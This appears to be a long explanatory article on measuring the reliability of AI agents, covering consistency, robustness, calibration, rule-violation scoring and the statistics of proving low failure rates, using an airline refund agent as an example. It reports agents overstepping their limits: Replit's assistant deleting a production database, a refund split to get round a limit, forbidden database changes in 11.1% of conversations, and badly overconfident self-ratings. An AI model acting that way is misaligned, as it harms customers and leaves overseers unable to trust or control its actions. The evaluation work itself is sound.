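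The tracker averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. All the agents repeated the mix of their actions more consistently (0.77 to 0.90) than the order (0.58 to 0.78), so an auditor may find quite different log records for two correct refunds. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

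An agent can score high on outcome consistency by repeatedly failing. The agent with the lowest average success rate, 16.7%, scored 0.80, mainly because it kept failing, while GPT-5.5, with a success rate of 71.1%, scored 0.71. pass^k rewards only successes, so it is the better choice for a buyer who wants a single measure of repeatability. Outcome consistency is more useful for diagnosis, if it is reported with the success rate.

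### What happens when conditions change slightly?

Real passengers don't all phrase a request the way a test designer would. To measure robustness to wording, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, write five new versions of each task with the same meaning, in the style of someone typing in a hurry. One question about a census became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". If Acc₀ is the success rate with the original wording and Acc_para the rate with the new versions, then

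prompt robustness = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1).

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. An agent that improves scores 1, because the formula caps the ratio.

The ratio compares averages, so it can miss changes in individual tasks. Suppose an agent solves the first eight of ten tasks with the original wording and the last eight with the new wording. It scores a perfect 1, even though the wording changed the result on four tasks.

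The researchers used the same formula for two other kinds of disturbance. In one, they changed the format of the data but not its content, so that a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and a departure at 14:00 became 2:00 PM. In the other, they made tools fail, with timeouts, server errors and incomplete responses.

Changes in wording hurt the agents' scores more than technical faults did. Eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00 when tools failed, whereas scores for changed wording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a bigger problem than an unfamiliar phrase. The effect of wording appeared mostly on GAIA, and they suggest this is because a misread question there can lead an agent to an entirely different web search, while an airline agent has few possible actions and tends to end up at the right one anyway.

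There is a less interesting explanation for the excellent scores on technical faults, which is that the test was easy. According to the code outline in the paper's appendix, the test software interferes with 20% of tool calls but then makes up to three attempts to let each of those calls through, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only when all three attempts fail. If the software runs as printed, that happens on

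0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1%

of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet an error in about one task in five. The authors say themselves that their disturbances cover only part of what agents face in practice. An airline whose booking system is slow every Monday morning shouldn't take much comfort from a 1.00.

### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

An unreliable agent is much easier to use if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. The airline could let it issue refunds when it is confident and have an employee review the other requests. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They chose this simple method because most customers can't look inside the models they buy. Three metrics compare the ratings with the results.

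Calibration asks whether the agent is right as often as it expects. The researchers sort the N runs into ten groups by confidence. For group b, with n_b runs, c̄_b is the average confidence and ȳ_b the share of successes. Then

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

If an agent says "90%" on 100 runs and 55 of them succeed, that group is off by 35 percentage points.

Discrimination asks whether the agent is more confident when it is right. Pair every successful run with every failed one. Then

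discrimination = (pairs with higher confidence in the success + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs.

Random ratings score 0.5 on average, and an agent that is always more confident in its successes scores 1.

The Brier score combines the two. If cᵢ is the agent's confidence on run i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

The original Brier score is the sum alone, so lower is better, but the researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, as with their other metrics. An agent scores highest on average by reporting its actual estimate of its probability of success.

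Agents A and B show why calibration isn't enough. If A recognises the two requests it can't handle, it can rate them 0% and the other eight 100%, and score 1 on all three metrics. If B can't tell from its own work which runs went wrong, its best option is to rate every run 80%. It is then perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, its Brier score is 0.84, and its ratings don't help the airline decide which refunds to review.

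Real agents have improved at calibration, the easier of these two skills. Princeton University's tracker shows calibration scores from 0.36 to 0.93, with the better scores among recent models, but discrimination scores only from 0.54 to 0.75. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest success rate, 80.0%, but shared the lowest discrimination score, so its confidence was barely better than chance at picking out its mistakes. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found every agent badly overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could improve their record even modestly by declining the tasks they were unsure about. These results weaken the case for reviewing only the doubtful refunds, at least when the agent itself decides which ones those are.

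### How much harm do the failures do?

The researchers use "safety" narrowly, to mean that failures do limited damage. They wrote a list of rules for each benchmark. The airline rules included charging and refunding the correct amounts, checking the customer's identity and not changing a booking without authorization. GPT-4o read the record of each run, including successful ones, and judged whether the agent had broken a rule.

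Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks without a violation. For the tasks with violations, the researchers weight the worst one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1), and S_harm is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine into

safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp) · (1 − S_harm),

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, it scores 0.95.

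Recent models broke fewer rules. Compliance in the tracker ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a mistake with money, which is a concern for anyone planning to deploy a refund agent. The paper describes the harm scores as generally high, meaning most violations were mild. In the tracker, however, 10 of the 15 agents scored 0.50 or below on S_harm, so their average violation was at least of medium severity.

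"Medium" also includes some fairly serious failures. The instructions to GPT-4o describe exposing personal information as a high-severity error, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula counts anything up to 8 points as medium. Because an AI model does the judging, its verdicts may also be wrong, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like these could have revealed the weakness in Replit's coding assistant before it deleted a production database. That seems plausible for a test of whether an agent obeys a ban on deleting data when the request is reworded. But they didn't test Replit's assistant, and the right test is easier to choose after the accident.

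### The trouble with a single score

Buyers like a single number, and the researchers provide one. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness:

R = (R_con + R_pred + R_rob) / 3.

The consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally. Predictability is the Brier score, and robustness is the average over the three kinds of disturbance.

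The paper deliberately leaves safety out of the overall score because the failures that matter most are rare and an average hides them. If an agent causes the gravest possible harm in 1% of its tasks, S_comp is 0.99 and S_harm is 0, so its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including safety in the average would usually raise an agent's overall score. GPT-5.5, for example, has an overall score of 0.84 and a safety score of 0.98, and averaging safety with the other three scores would give 0.87. The paper therefore reports safety separately and recommends treating any decline in it as a reason not to deploy.

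This is a good decision, but it doesn't go far enough, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that causes a disaster in one task in a hundred gets the same score as an agent that makes a trivial slip in four tasks in a hundred (0.01 × 1 = 0.04 × 0.25). An airline would accept the second agent and reject the first, so it needs the number of severe violations and a description of each, which a score between 0 and 1 can't provide.

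The overall score has a similar weakness, because a strength in one area makes up for a failing in another. The tracker lists two agents with success rates of about 50%. One has an outcome consistency of 0.55, the lowest of all 15 agents, and the other has 0.67. The less consistent agent has the higher overall score, 0.80 against 0.77, mostly because it handles disturbances better and rates its own confidence more accurately. An airline that has to treat identical claims identically could easily pick the wrong agent if it relied on the overall score.

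The score also depends on the tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall score of 0.89 on one benchmark and 0.79 on the other, mainly because consistency falls from 0.84 to 0.61. The combined score of 0.84 therefore doesn't describe the agent's behavior on either benchmark.

### Has reliability really fallen behind?

The study's main finding is that reliability improved much less than success rates over 24 months of new models. Google's models show the pattern:

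| Upgrade | Benchmark | Success rate | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Success rates rise faster than reliability scores in every row. But the two columns measure different things, and the reliability scores had less room to rise because they started closer to the top of their scale. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining gap each upgrade closed. On GAIA, the Pro upgrade eliminated half of the failures but less than a fifth of the shortfall in reliability, so reliability did lag. On τ-bench, the Flash upgrade cut both roughly in half.

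The finding is therefore much stronger for GAIA's open-ended tasks than for the structured airline ones. The researchers also see a difference between the benchmarks, and report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. A company with a narrow customer-service agent has some reason to expect a better model to be more reliable too, but would still have to test the agent to find out.

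### Is reliability just another name for capability?

One could argue that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately from capability, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. On this view, developers should just make agents more capable, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. Two agents with the same success rate below 100% can fail in different ways, as A and B do. An agent may also do well on a benchmark but fail when the wording changes slightly, which the success rate can't show.

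A buyer who already knows an agent's success rate learns little from its overall reliability score, though the separate metrics generally add more. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the correlation between success rate and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. One reason is that the Brier score penalizes high confidence on failed tasks, so a confident agent is penalized more if it fails often. Outcome consistency is less closely related to success rate, with a correlation of only about 0.43.

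Another objection is that reliability, as these metrics define it, isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool is useless if it produces the same ten ideas every time. An agent that varies its plan may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent, and a model may need to explore during training to discover better strategies.

The paper's response is that each user can change the weights or leave out metrics that don't fit. This is sensible for a company choosing an agent for its own use, but riskier when a vendor sets the formula, because the weights can change the ranking. With equal weights, GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 and trails the second-place agent, which scores 0.86. Without consistency, GPT-5.5 rises to 0.89 and overtakes that agent, which scores 0.88. A vendor could defend either formula and would presumably prefer the one that ranks its product higher. Anyone who reports a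 combined score should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results and also publish the separate scores.

### Measure first or define first?

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition for AI agents because it requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that agents currently have none of these. For example, an agent may reach the right result by an unacceptable route, and a general-purpose assistant may face almost any request. They describe their own metrics as a first step and want measurement and formal definitions to develop together.

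Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers (the "operational envelope") and documented evidence. For the airline, the envelope might be refund requests in English about its own tickets while the booking system is working. They recommend reporting success in all of k runs. They include the four Princeton dimensions and add recoverability and governability. For the refund agent, these two would presumably mean whether the airline can reverse a wrong payment and whether a person can stop the agent in time.

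Their framework also sorts failures into four levels by where they arise. The first level is a technical component, such as a model that misreads the fare rules. The second is the agent's working loop, for example if it keeps retrying a payment that has already gone through. The third is conduct, which would cover the agent that split up the $600 refund. The fourth is the wider network and its governance, as when a second agent approves refunds without checking the first agent's reasoning. Sorting failures this way helps engineers because each level calls for different repairs. The Princeton scores show that an agent is inconsistent but not where the inconsistency comes from.

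The Princeton argument against the classical definition is strong for a general-purpose assistant but much weaker for the airline's agent. The airline has its fare rules in writing, a list of permitted tools and years of past refund requests, so it can define failure and estimate how often each kind of request will arrive. Most companies that ask a third party for proof are also deploying an agent for a particular job, and they can supply the definitions that Pan and colleagues require.

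An agent's result can depend on how reliability is defined. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether a passenger is owed a refund and passes the case to an employee. If the correct outcome was a refund, τ-bench counts the run as a failure because the final database doesn't match the expected one. Pan and colleagues would count the run as reliable, because an agent that lacks a sound basis for a decision should ask for help. They would also count a correct refund as a failure if the agent reached it through invalid reasoning. This rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached the decision.

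## How many test runs does it take to establish a failure rate?

Suppose an airline has defined failure and collected last year's refund requests. It draws 100 of them at random and gives each one to its agent once, and the agent gets all 100 right. The observed failure rate is zero, but an agent that fails on 2% of requests would also get all 100 right 13% of the time. The airline therefore can't conclude that its agent never fails. It can only work out which failure rates would make 100 correct results unlikely.

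### What a clean result proves

If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce the clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains possible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean runs, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3%. The exact formula is better for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

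The 95% describes the testing method. If an agent is worse than the bound, a checker who always follows the rule will pass it at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular agent is worse than the bound also depends on what the airline knew before the test.

The table shows roughly how many runs a checker needs for 95% confidence.

| Reliability to be shown | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
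|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

Each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as many test runs, and popular test sets are too small to establish even the rate in the second row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does this calculation for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts will still produce no harmful answers 73% of the time. The largest set in that review has 2,100 prompts, and getting no harmful answers from it shows only that the rate is below 0.14%.

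### After the first failure

A single failure raises the requirement by more than half. The bound is now the rate at which the agent would fail once or not at all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

Statisticians call this, and its versions for more failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies that software has learned by trial and error, applies it to a modest target of 95% reliability at 90% confidence. Demonstrating that takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

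A tester has to decide how many failures to allow before the test begins. Suppose the tester plans on 299 clean runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 runs with one failure allowed. Either plan is valid if chosen in advance, but switching between them gives an agent with a true failure rate of 1% two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Restarting the 299-run test is worse, since the same agent will pass at least one of three separate tests 14% of the time. Proper sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies, which lets the tester stop early while controlling the risk of a wrong verdict.

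Good agents can also fail strict tests. An agent that is exactly 99% reliable gets through 299 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable fails at least once in about a quarter of such tests. So a vendor that wants to prove 99% reliability needs either an agent much better than its claim or a longer test that allows some failures.

### Why 130 runs can be worth only 31

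All of this assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't independent. Agent A from the previous section always handles the same eight requests correctly and always gets the other two wrong. If a tester runs one of the eight 300 times, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 1%, but A fails on a fifth of its requests. The 300 runs show that A handles that one request well, but they don't test how it handles half-used tickets.

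Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to agree. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is 0 if repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one and 1 if the runs always agree. The variance of the average of m runs contains m terms for the single runs and m(m − 1) terms for pairs of runs. It is therefore larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

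design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent runs. The Princeton researchers planned 130 runs, five for each of 26 airline tasks. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the 130 runs are equivalent to about 31 independent ones. For an agent with a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points instead of 7. If the agent never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be roughly 9% instead of 2.3%.

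Repeating the same tasks more times adds little information. Running each of the 26 tasks 100 times produces 2,600 runs, but these provide only about as much information as 32 independent runs. The airline would learn far more by trying 26 new requests once each.

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, but one can check it roughly. If s is an agent's success rate and C its outcome consistency, then

ρ = 1 − (1 − C) / (4s(1 − s)).

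This gives 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, as it should. For GPT-5.5, with a success rate of 71.1% and a consistency of 0.71, it gives about 0.65, and somewhat less after correcting for the small number of runs. The success rate and consistency are both averages over two benchmarks, so this estimate is rough. With a ρ of 0.6, the 130 runs would be equivalent to only 38 independent runs.

Repeated runs also agreed strongly in other data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed tests of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The paper's statistical model therefore gives less weight to an AI model's additional runs of the same task.

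Runs can also be correlated because of how the tester carries them out. For example, a slow server may spoil every run launched on the same afternoon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches in the same organisation's data, and found no sign of extra agreement within batches overall. However, the check would have caught a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

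### What official guidance says about the numbers

Repeated runs are valuable for measuring how the agent performs on the test itself. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a report in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only a sample of that population, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

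A certificate for the refund agent would have to cover generalized accuracy, since next month's passengers won't send the same 26 requests used in the test. A tester who computes a margin of error for accuracy on those 26 requests and reports it as the margin for generalized accuracy will overstate what the test has shown.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. This method can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, several models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, but their results varied less between questions.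 The method gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions about the data.

There is less guidance written specifically for agents and third parties. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft that covers agents as well as language models and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is addressed to third-party evaluators. It advises them to balance cost against statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference), which depends on the number of test items. But it doesn't cover tests of agents or how to interpret results, so evaluators must look elsewhere to learn what they can conclude when an agent completes 300 tasks.

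### Where testing runs out

Engineers debated decades ago how much testing it takes to establish a failure rate for aircraft software. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without such an error. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software running continuously, or about 340 years for a thousand copies.

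In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands. But showing that degree of independence takes as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

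The objection is stronger for AI agents. An airline might have a second agent check every refund. If each agent errs on 1% of requests and the errors are independent, both would err on only 0.01% of refunds. But Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates understates the combined rate. If the second agent misses half of the first one's errors, the combined rate is 0.5%.

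Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what somebody should expect of a program after a long period without failures. In the version for separate runs, an observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees n clean runs, should put the chance that the next n will also be clean at

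(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

or about one half. A thousand correct refunds in a row make another thousand an even bet. Someone who wants to be confident of a million needs either a record of comparable length or strong reasons for confidence that don't come from the test.

Running enough tests is more practical for most agents than for aircraft. An airline can run hundreds of copies of its refund agent at once, and each run takes minutes, so it can do 300,000 runs if it can pay for them. Different, realistic requests with known right answers are harder to get. If an employee needs five minutes to decide what the airline owes on each request, 3,000 requests take 250 hours, which is feasible, but 300,000 take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

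### Can earlier evidence fill the gap?

The main reply to these results is that a test is rarely the only evidence. Bayesian methods start with a probability based on what the assessor already knows and update it with the test results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the airline has good reason to be 90% sure that its agent fails on no more than 0.001% of requests, and assumes that the rate is otherwise 1%. An agent with the higher rate would get through 300 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. After 300 clean runs, the airline can therefore be 99.5% sure that its agent's failure rate is no more than 0.001%, with a thousandth of the testing in the table.

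The result depends heavily on the failure rate assumed for the bad agent. If that agent fails on 0.1% of requests instead of 1%, it passes the same test 74% of the time, and the airline's confidence rises only from 90% to about 92%. The test can rule out an agent with the higher failure rate but does little to rule out one with the lower rate, and the airline had no particular reason to assume the higher one.

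Littlewood and others later developed a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only a belief they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. In the airline's case, that belief is the 90%. The worst case for the remaining 10% is a failure rate of roughly one in 300, which is low enough that the agent would pass the test fairly often but high enough to matter. Even so, after 300 clean runs, the chance that the next refund is wrong is at most about 0.014%. Without the prior belief, the observer in Littlewood and Strigini's argument would put it at 0.33%.

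This is a real gain, but the result now depends on whether the 90% belief is justified. A checker can justify such a belief about a fixed rule, like the $200 limit, by reading the rule. The checker can't do the same for the model that decides who deserves a refund, and a vendor's confidence in its own product isn't a substitute. A third party that used this method would have to publish the prior belief and the reasons for it along with the test results.

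Long operation also provides evidence. An airline that handles 2,000 refund requests a day reaches 300,000 in 150 days, and these are real requests in their natural proportions. But a failure counts only if somebody notices it, and passengers who receive money they aren't owed seldom complain. If the airline detects a share d of its agent's failures and has detected none in n requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n·d). If half of the failures go unnoticed, 300,000 requests with no detected failure support a bound of 0.002% instead of 0.001%. The airline can estimate d only by checking a random sample of cases that nobody complained about.

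### A hundred steps in a row

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If an agent succeeds on 99% of steps, and each step is independent of the others, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it must succeed on 99.99% of steps. The same calculation applies to separate test runs. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure.

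Testing the steps separately doesn't save any work. Showing 99% reliability on a 100-step task takes about 300 runs without a failure, which contain 30,000 steps. Showing 99.99% reliability on a single step takes the same number of steps without a failure.

The 37% also depends on the steps being independent. Suppose that every step succeeds in nine tasks out of ten, while in the tenth each step has a 90% chance of success. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent completes about 90% of its tasks because its errors are concentrated in a few of them. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes will also do better than 37%, and one that builds on its early mistakes may do worse.

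The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that gives agents software tasks and compares them with people. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an agent completes with a given probability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the results. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from

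T(q) = T(50%) · ln q / ln 0.5.

On this curve, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allowed the failure risk per minute to rise or fall during a task. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This would mean that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones.

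Zhao has since shown that such data can't establish that the risk falls during a task. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per minute on half of all tasks and a 10% risk on the other half. It completes 63% of ten-minute tasks. If the risk were the same for all tasks, it would complete 6% of hour-long tasks, but it actually completes 27%, almost all of them from the easier half. The risk appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

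Repeated runs can help tell these explanations apart. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within a task, two successes in a row on 30-minute tasks should be as common as one success on a 60-minute task, because the total risk is the same. Two successes should be rarer if the risk falls during a task, because the agent goes through the riskier early part twice, and more common if the risk rises.

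Zhao found no model in METR's data for which this comparison clearly showed a falling risk. For the five most capable models in the older of two data sets, the comparison pointed to a rising risk. Nine of the ten most capable models in the newer data set also seemed to have a rising risk, but this result disappeared for all nine when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, excluding those whose length it had estimated. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues, and is no harder per minute. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the results would look the same as a rising risk.

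The evidence doesn't justify estimating a task's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps, or correcting that estimate to a more reassuring figure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for multi-step tasks, warns that these certificates hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing the assumptions can substantially change the certified figure. An airline whose agent handles claims that take 100 steps should test whole claims.

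### An hour-long task or a fifteen-minute one?

METR's results also show that an agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate a buyer demands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A vendor could accurately have described it as an agent for either hour-long or 15-minute tasks. Across the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. METR said it had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon confidently.

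Most buyers need more than 95% reliability, so they have to extrapolate, and the answer depends on which curve they use. The table applies three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last column uses METR's type of curve, with its slope set so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Success rate demanded | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
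|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds |

The curves give fairly similar estimates where there are data, but very different ones at the high success rates buyers need. In Hamilton's analysis, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve was a twentieth of the one under METR's curve, although both fitted the observed results about equally well. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A horizon of 0.7 seconds isn't a meaningful prediction, because every software task takes a person longer than that.

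The horizons for lower success rates are also less certain than they look. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

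### Do critical jobs need five nines?

In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University wrote that autonomous agents in critical domains need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), and that no current agent comes close.

The second claim is well supported for the tasks they tested, because high reliability is much easier to refute than to prove. An agent that is 99.9% reliable has about a one in 22,000 chance of failing two of its first ten independent tasks. The best agent in the Princeton study failed on about a fifth of its runs. But the study couldn't have confirmed 99.9% reliability, because even a perfect result on all 191 of its tasks would only have shown a failure rate below about 1.6%. The tasks also had nothing to do with power stations or water supplies. In a separate comment to NIST later that month, the researchers called their findings preliminary and based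 on a limited set of benchmarks.

The first claim is a reasonable guess, but it lacks a unit. At 1,000 decisions a day, 99.9% reliability per decision means an average of one failure a day, and 99.999% means one every 100 days. Whether either is acceptable depends on what a failure does and whether someone can reverse it. A buyer can set a requirement more directly by dividing the number of failures it could tolerate in a year by the number of decisions, which gives the highest acceptable failure rate. An airline that handles 100,000 refunds a year and can tolerate 100 wrong ones needs 99.9% reliability, even though refunds aren't critical infrastructure. A plant where one wrong command could kill somebody may need a failure rate far below 0.001%, or a safeguard that makes the command impossible.

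The Princeton researchers also find it implausible that agents will reach these levels within a few years without research aimed specifically at reliability. They argue that the last percentage points of failure are exponentially harder to remove. Ord's half-life model gives a more optimistic forecast. If the doubling time stays at the seven months METR reported in 2025, each extra nine of reliability on a task of fixed length takes about two more years. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, each takes more than three years. Both forecasts extend the trend beyond the range where anyone has measured it.

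Measuring 99.9% reliability also requires an unusually accurate answer key. Errors had already ruled out almost half of the original airline tasks. If one answer in 200 is wrong, a perfect agent will appear to be only 99.5% reliable, no matter how many more runs are added.

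## Whose tasks are tested, and who decides what counts as success?

Even a supplier that does thousands of runs measures a failure rate only for the tasks it chose. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of simple requests and 20% of disputed ones, where the passenger and the airline disagree about what the fare rules allow. If a regional airline buys the agent and 5% of its requests are disputed, the agent will fail on 1.95% of all requests (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%). If a travel agency buys the same agent to handle complaints, half of which are disputed, it will fail on 10.5%.

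### What an average hides

If one request in five in the supplier's own test was disputed, the supplier will report a failure rate of 4.8%. This is more than twice what the airline will see and less than half of what the agency will see. Neither buyer can correct the figure, because very different agents could have produced it:

| Fails on simple requests | Fails on disputed requests | Supplier's test | Airline | Agency |
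|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 1.95% | 10.5% |
| 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 6% | 0% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |

A buyer who relies on the average can also choose the wrong product. A rival agent that fails on 4% of simple requests and 10% of disputed ones would score 5.2% on the supplier's test, slightly worse than the first agent. But the rival would be the better choice for the agency, because it would fail on only 7% of the agency's requests.

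Buyers need the failure rate for each kind of request so they can weight the rates by their own traffic. They also need the number of runs behind each rate, because the rare kinds often have few. If the supplier tested 40 disputed requests and the agent failed on eight, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 36%, so the agency should expect between 5% and 18% overall. The overall estimate assumes the agency's disputes are about as hard as the supplier's.

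*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and counted how often they made a database change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that can't be cancelled. Without extra safeguards, this happened in 11.1% of conversations. But the rate was 19.3% on the 50 airline tasks and 0.8% on the 40 retail tasks, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different overall rate.

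Part of the gap may come from how many tasks the agent should refuse, because those tasks can lead it to make a forbidden change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set in the original τ-bench.

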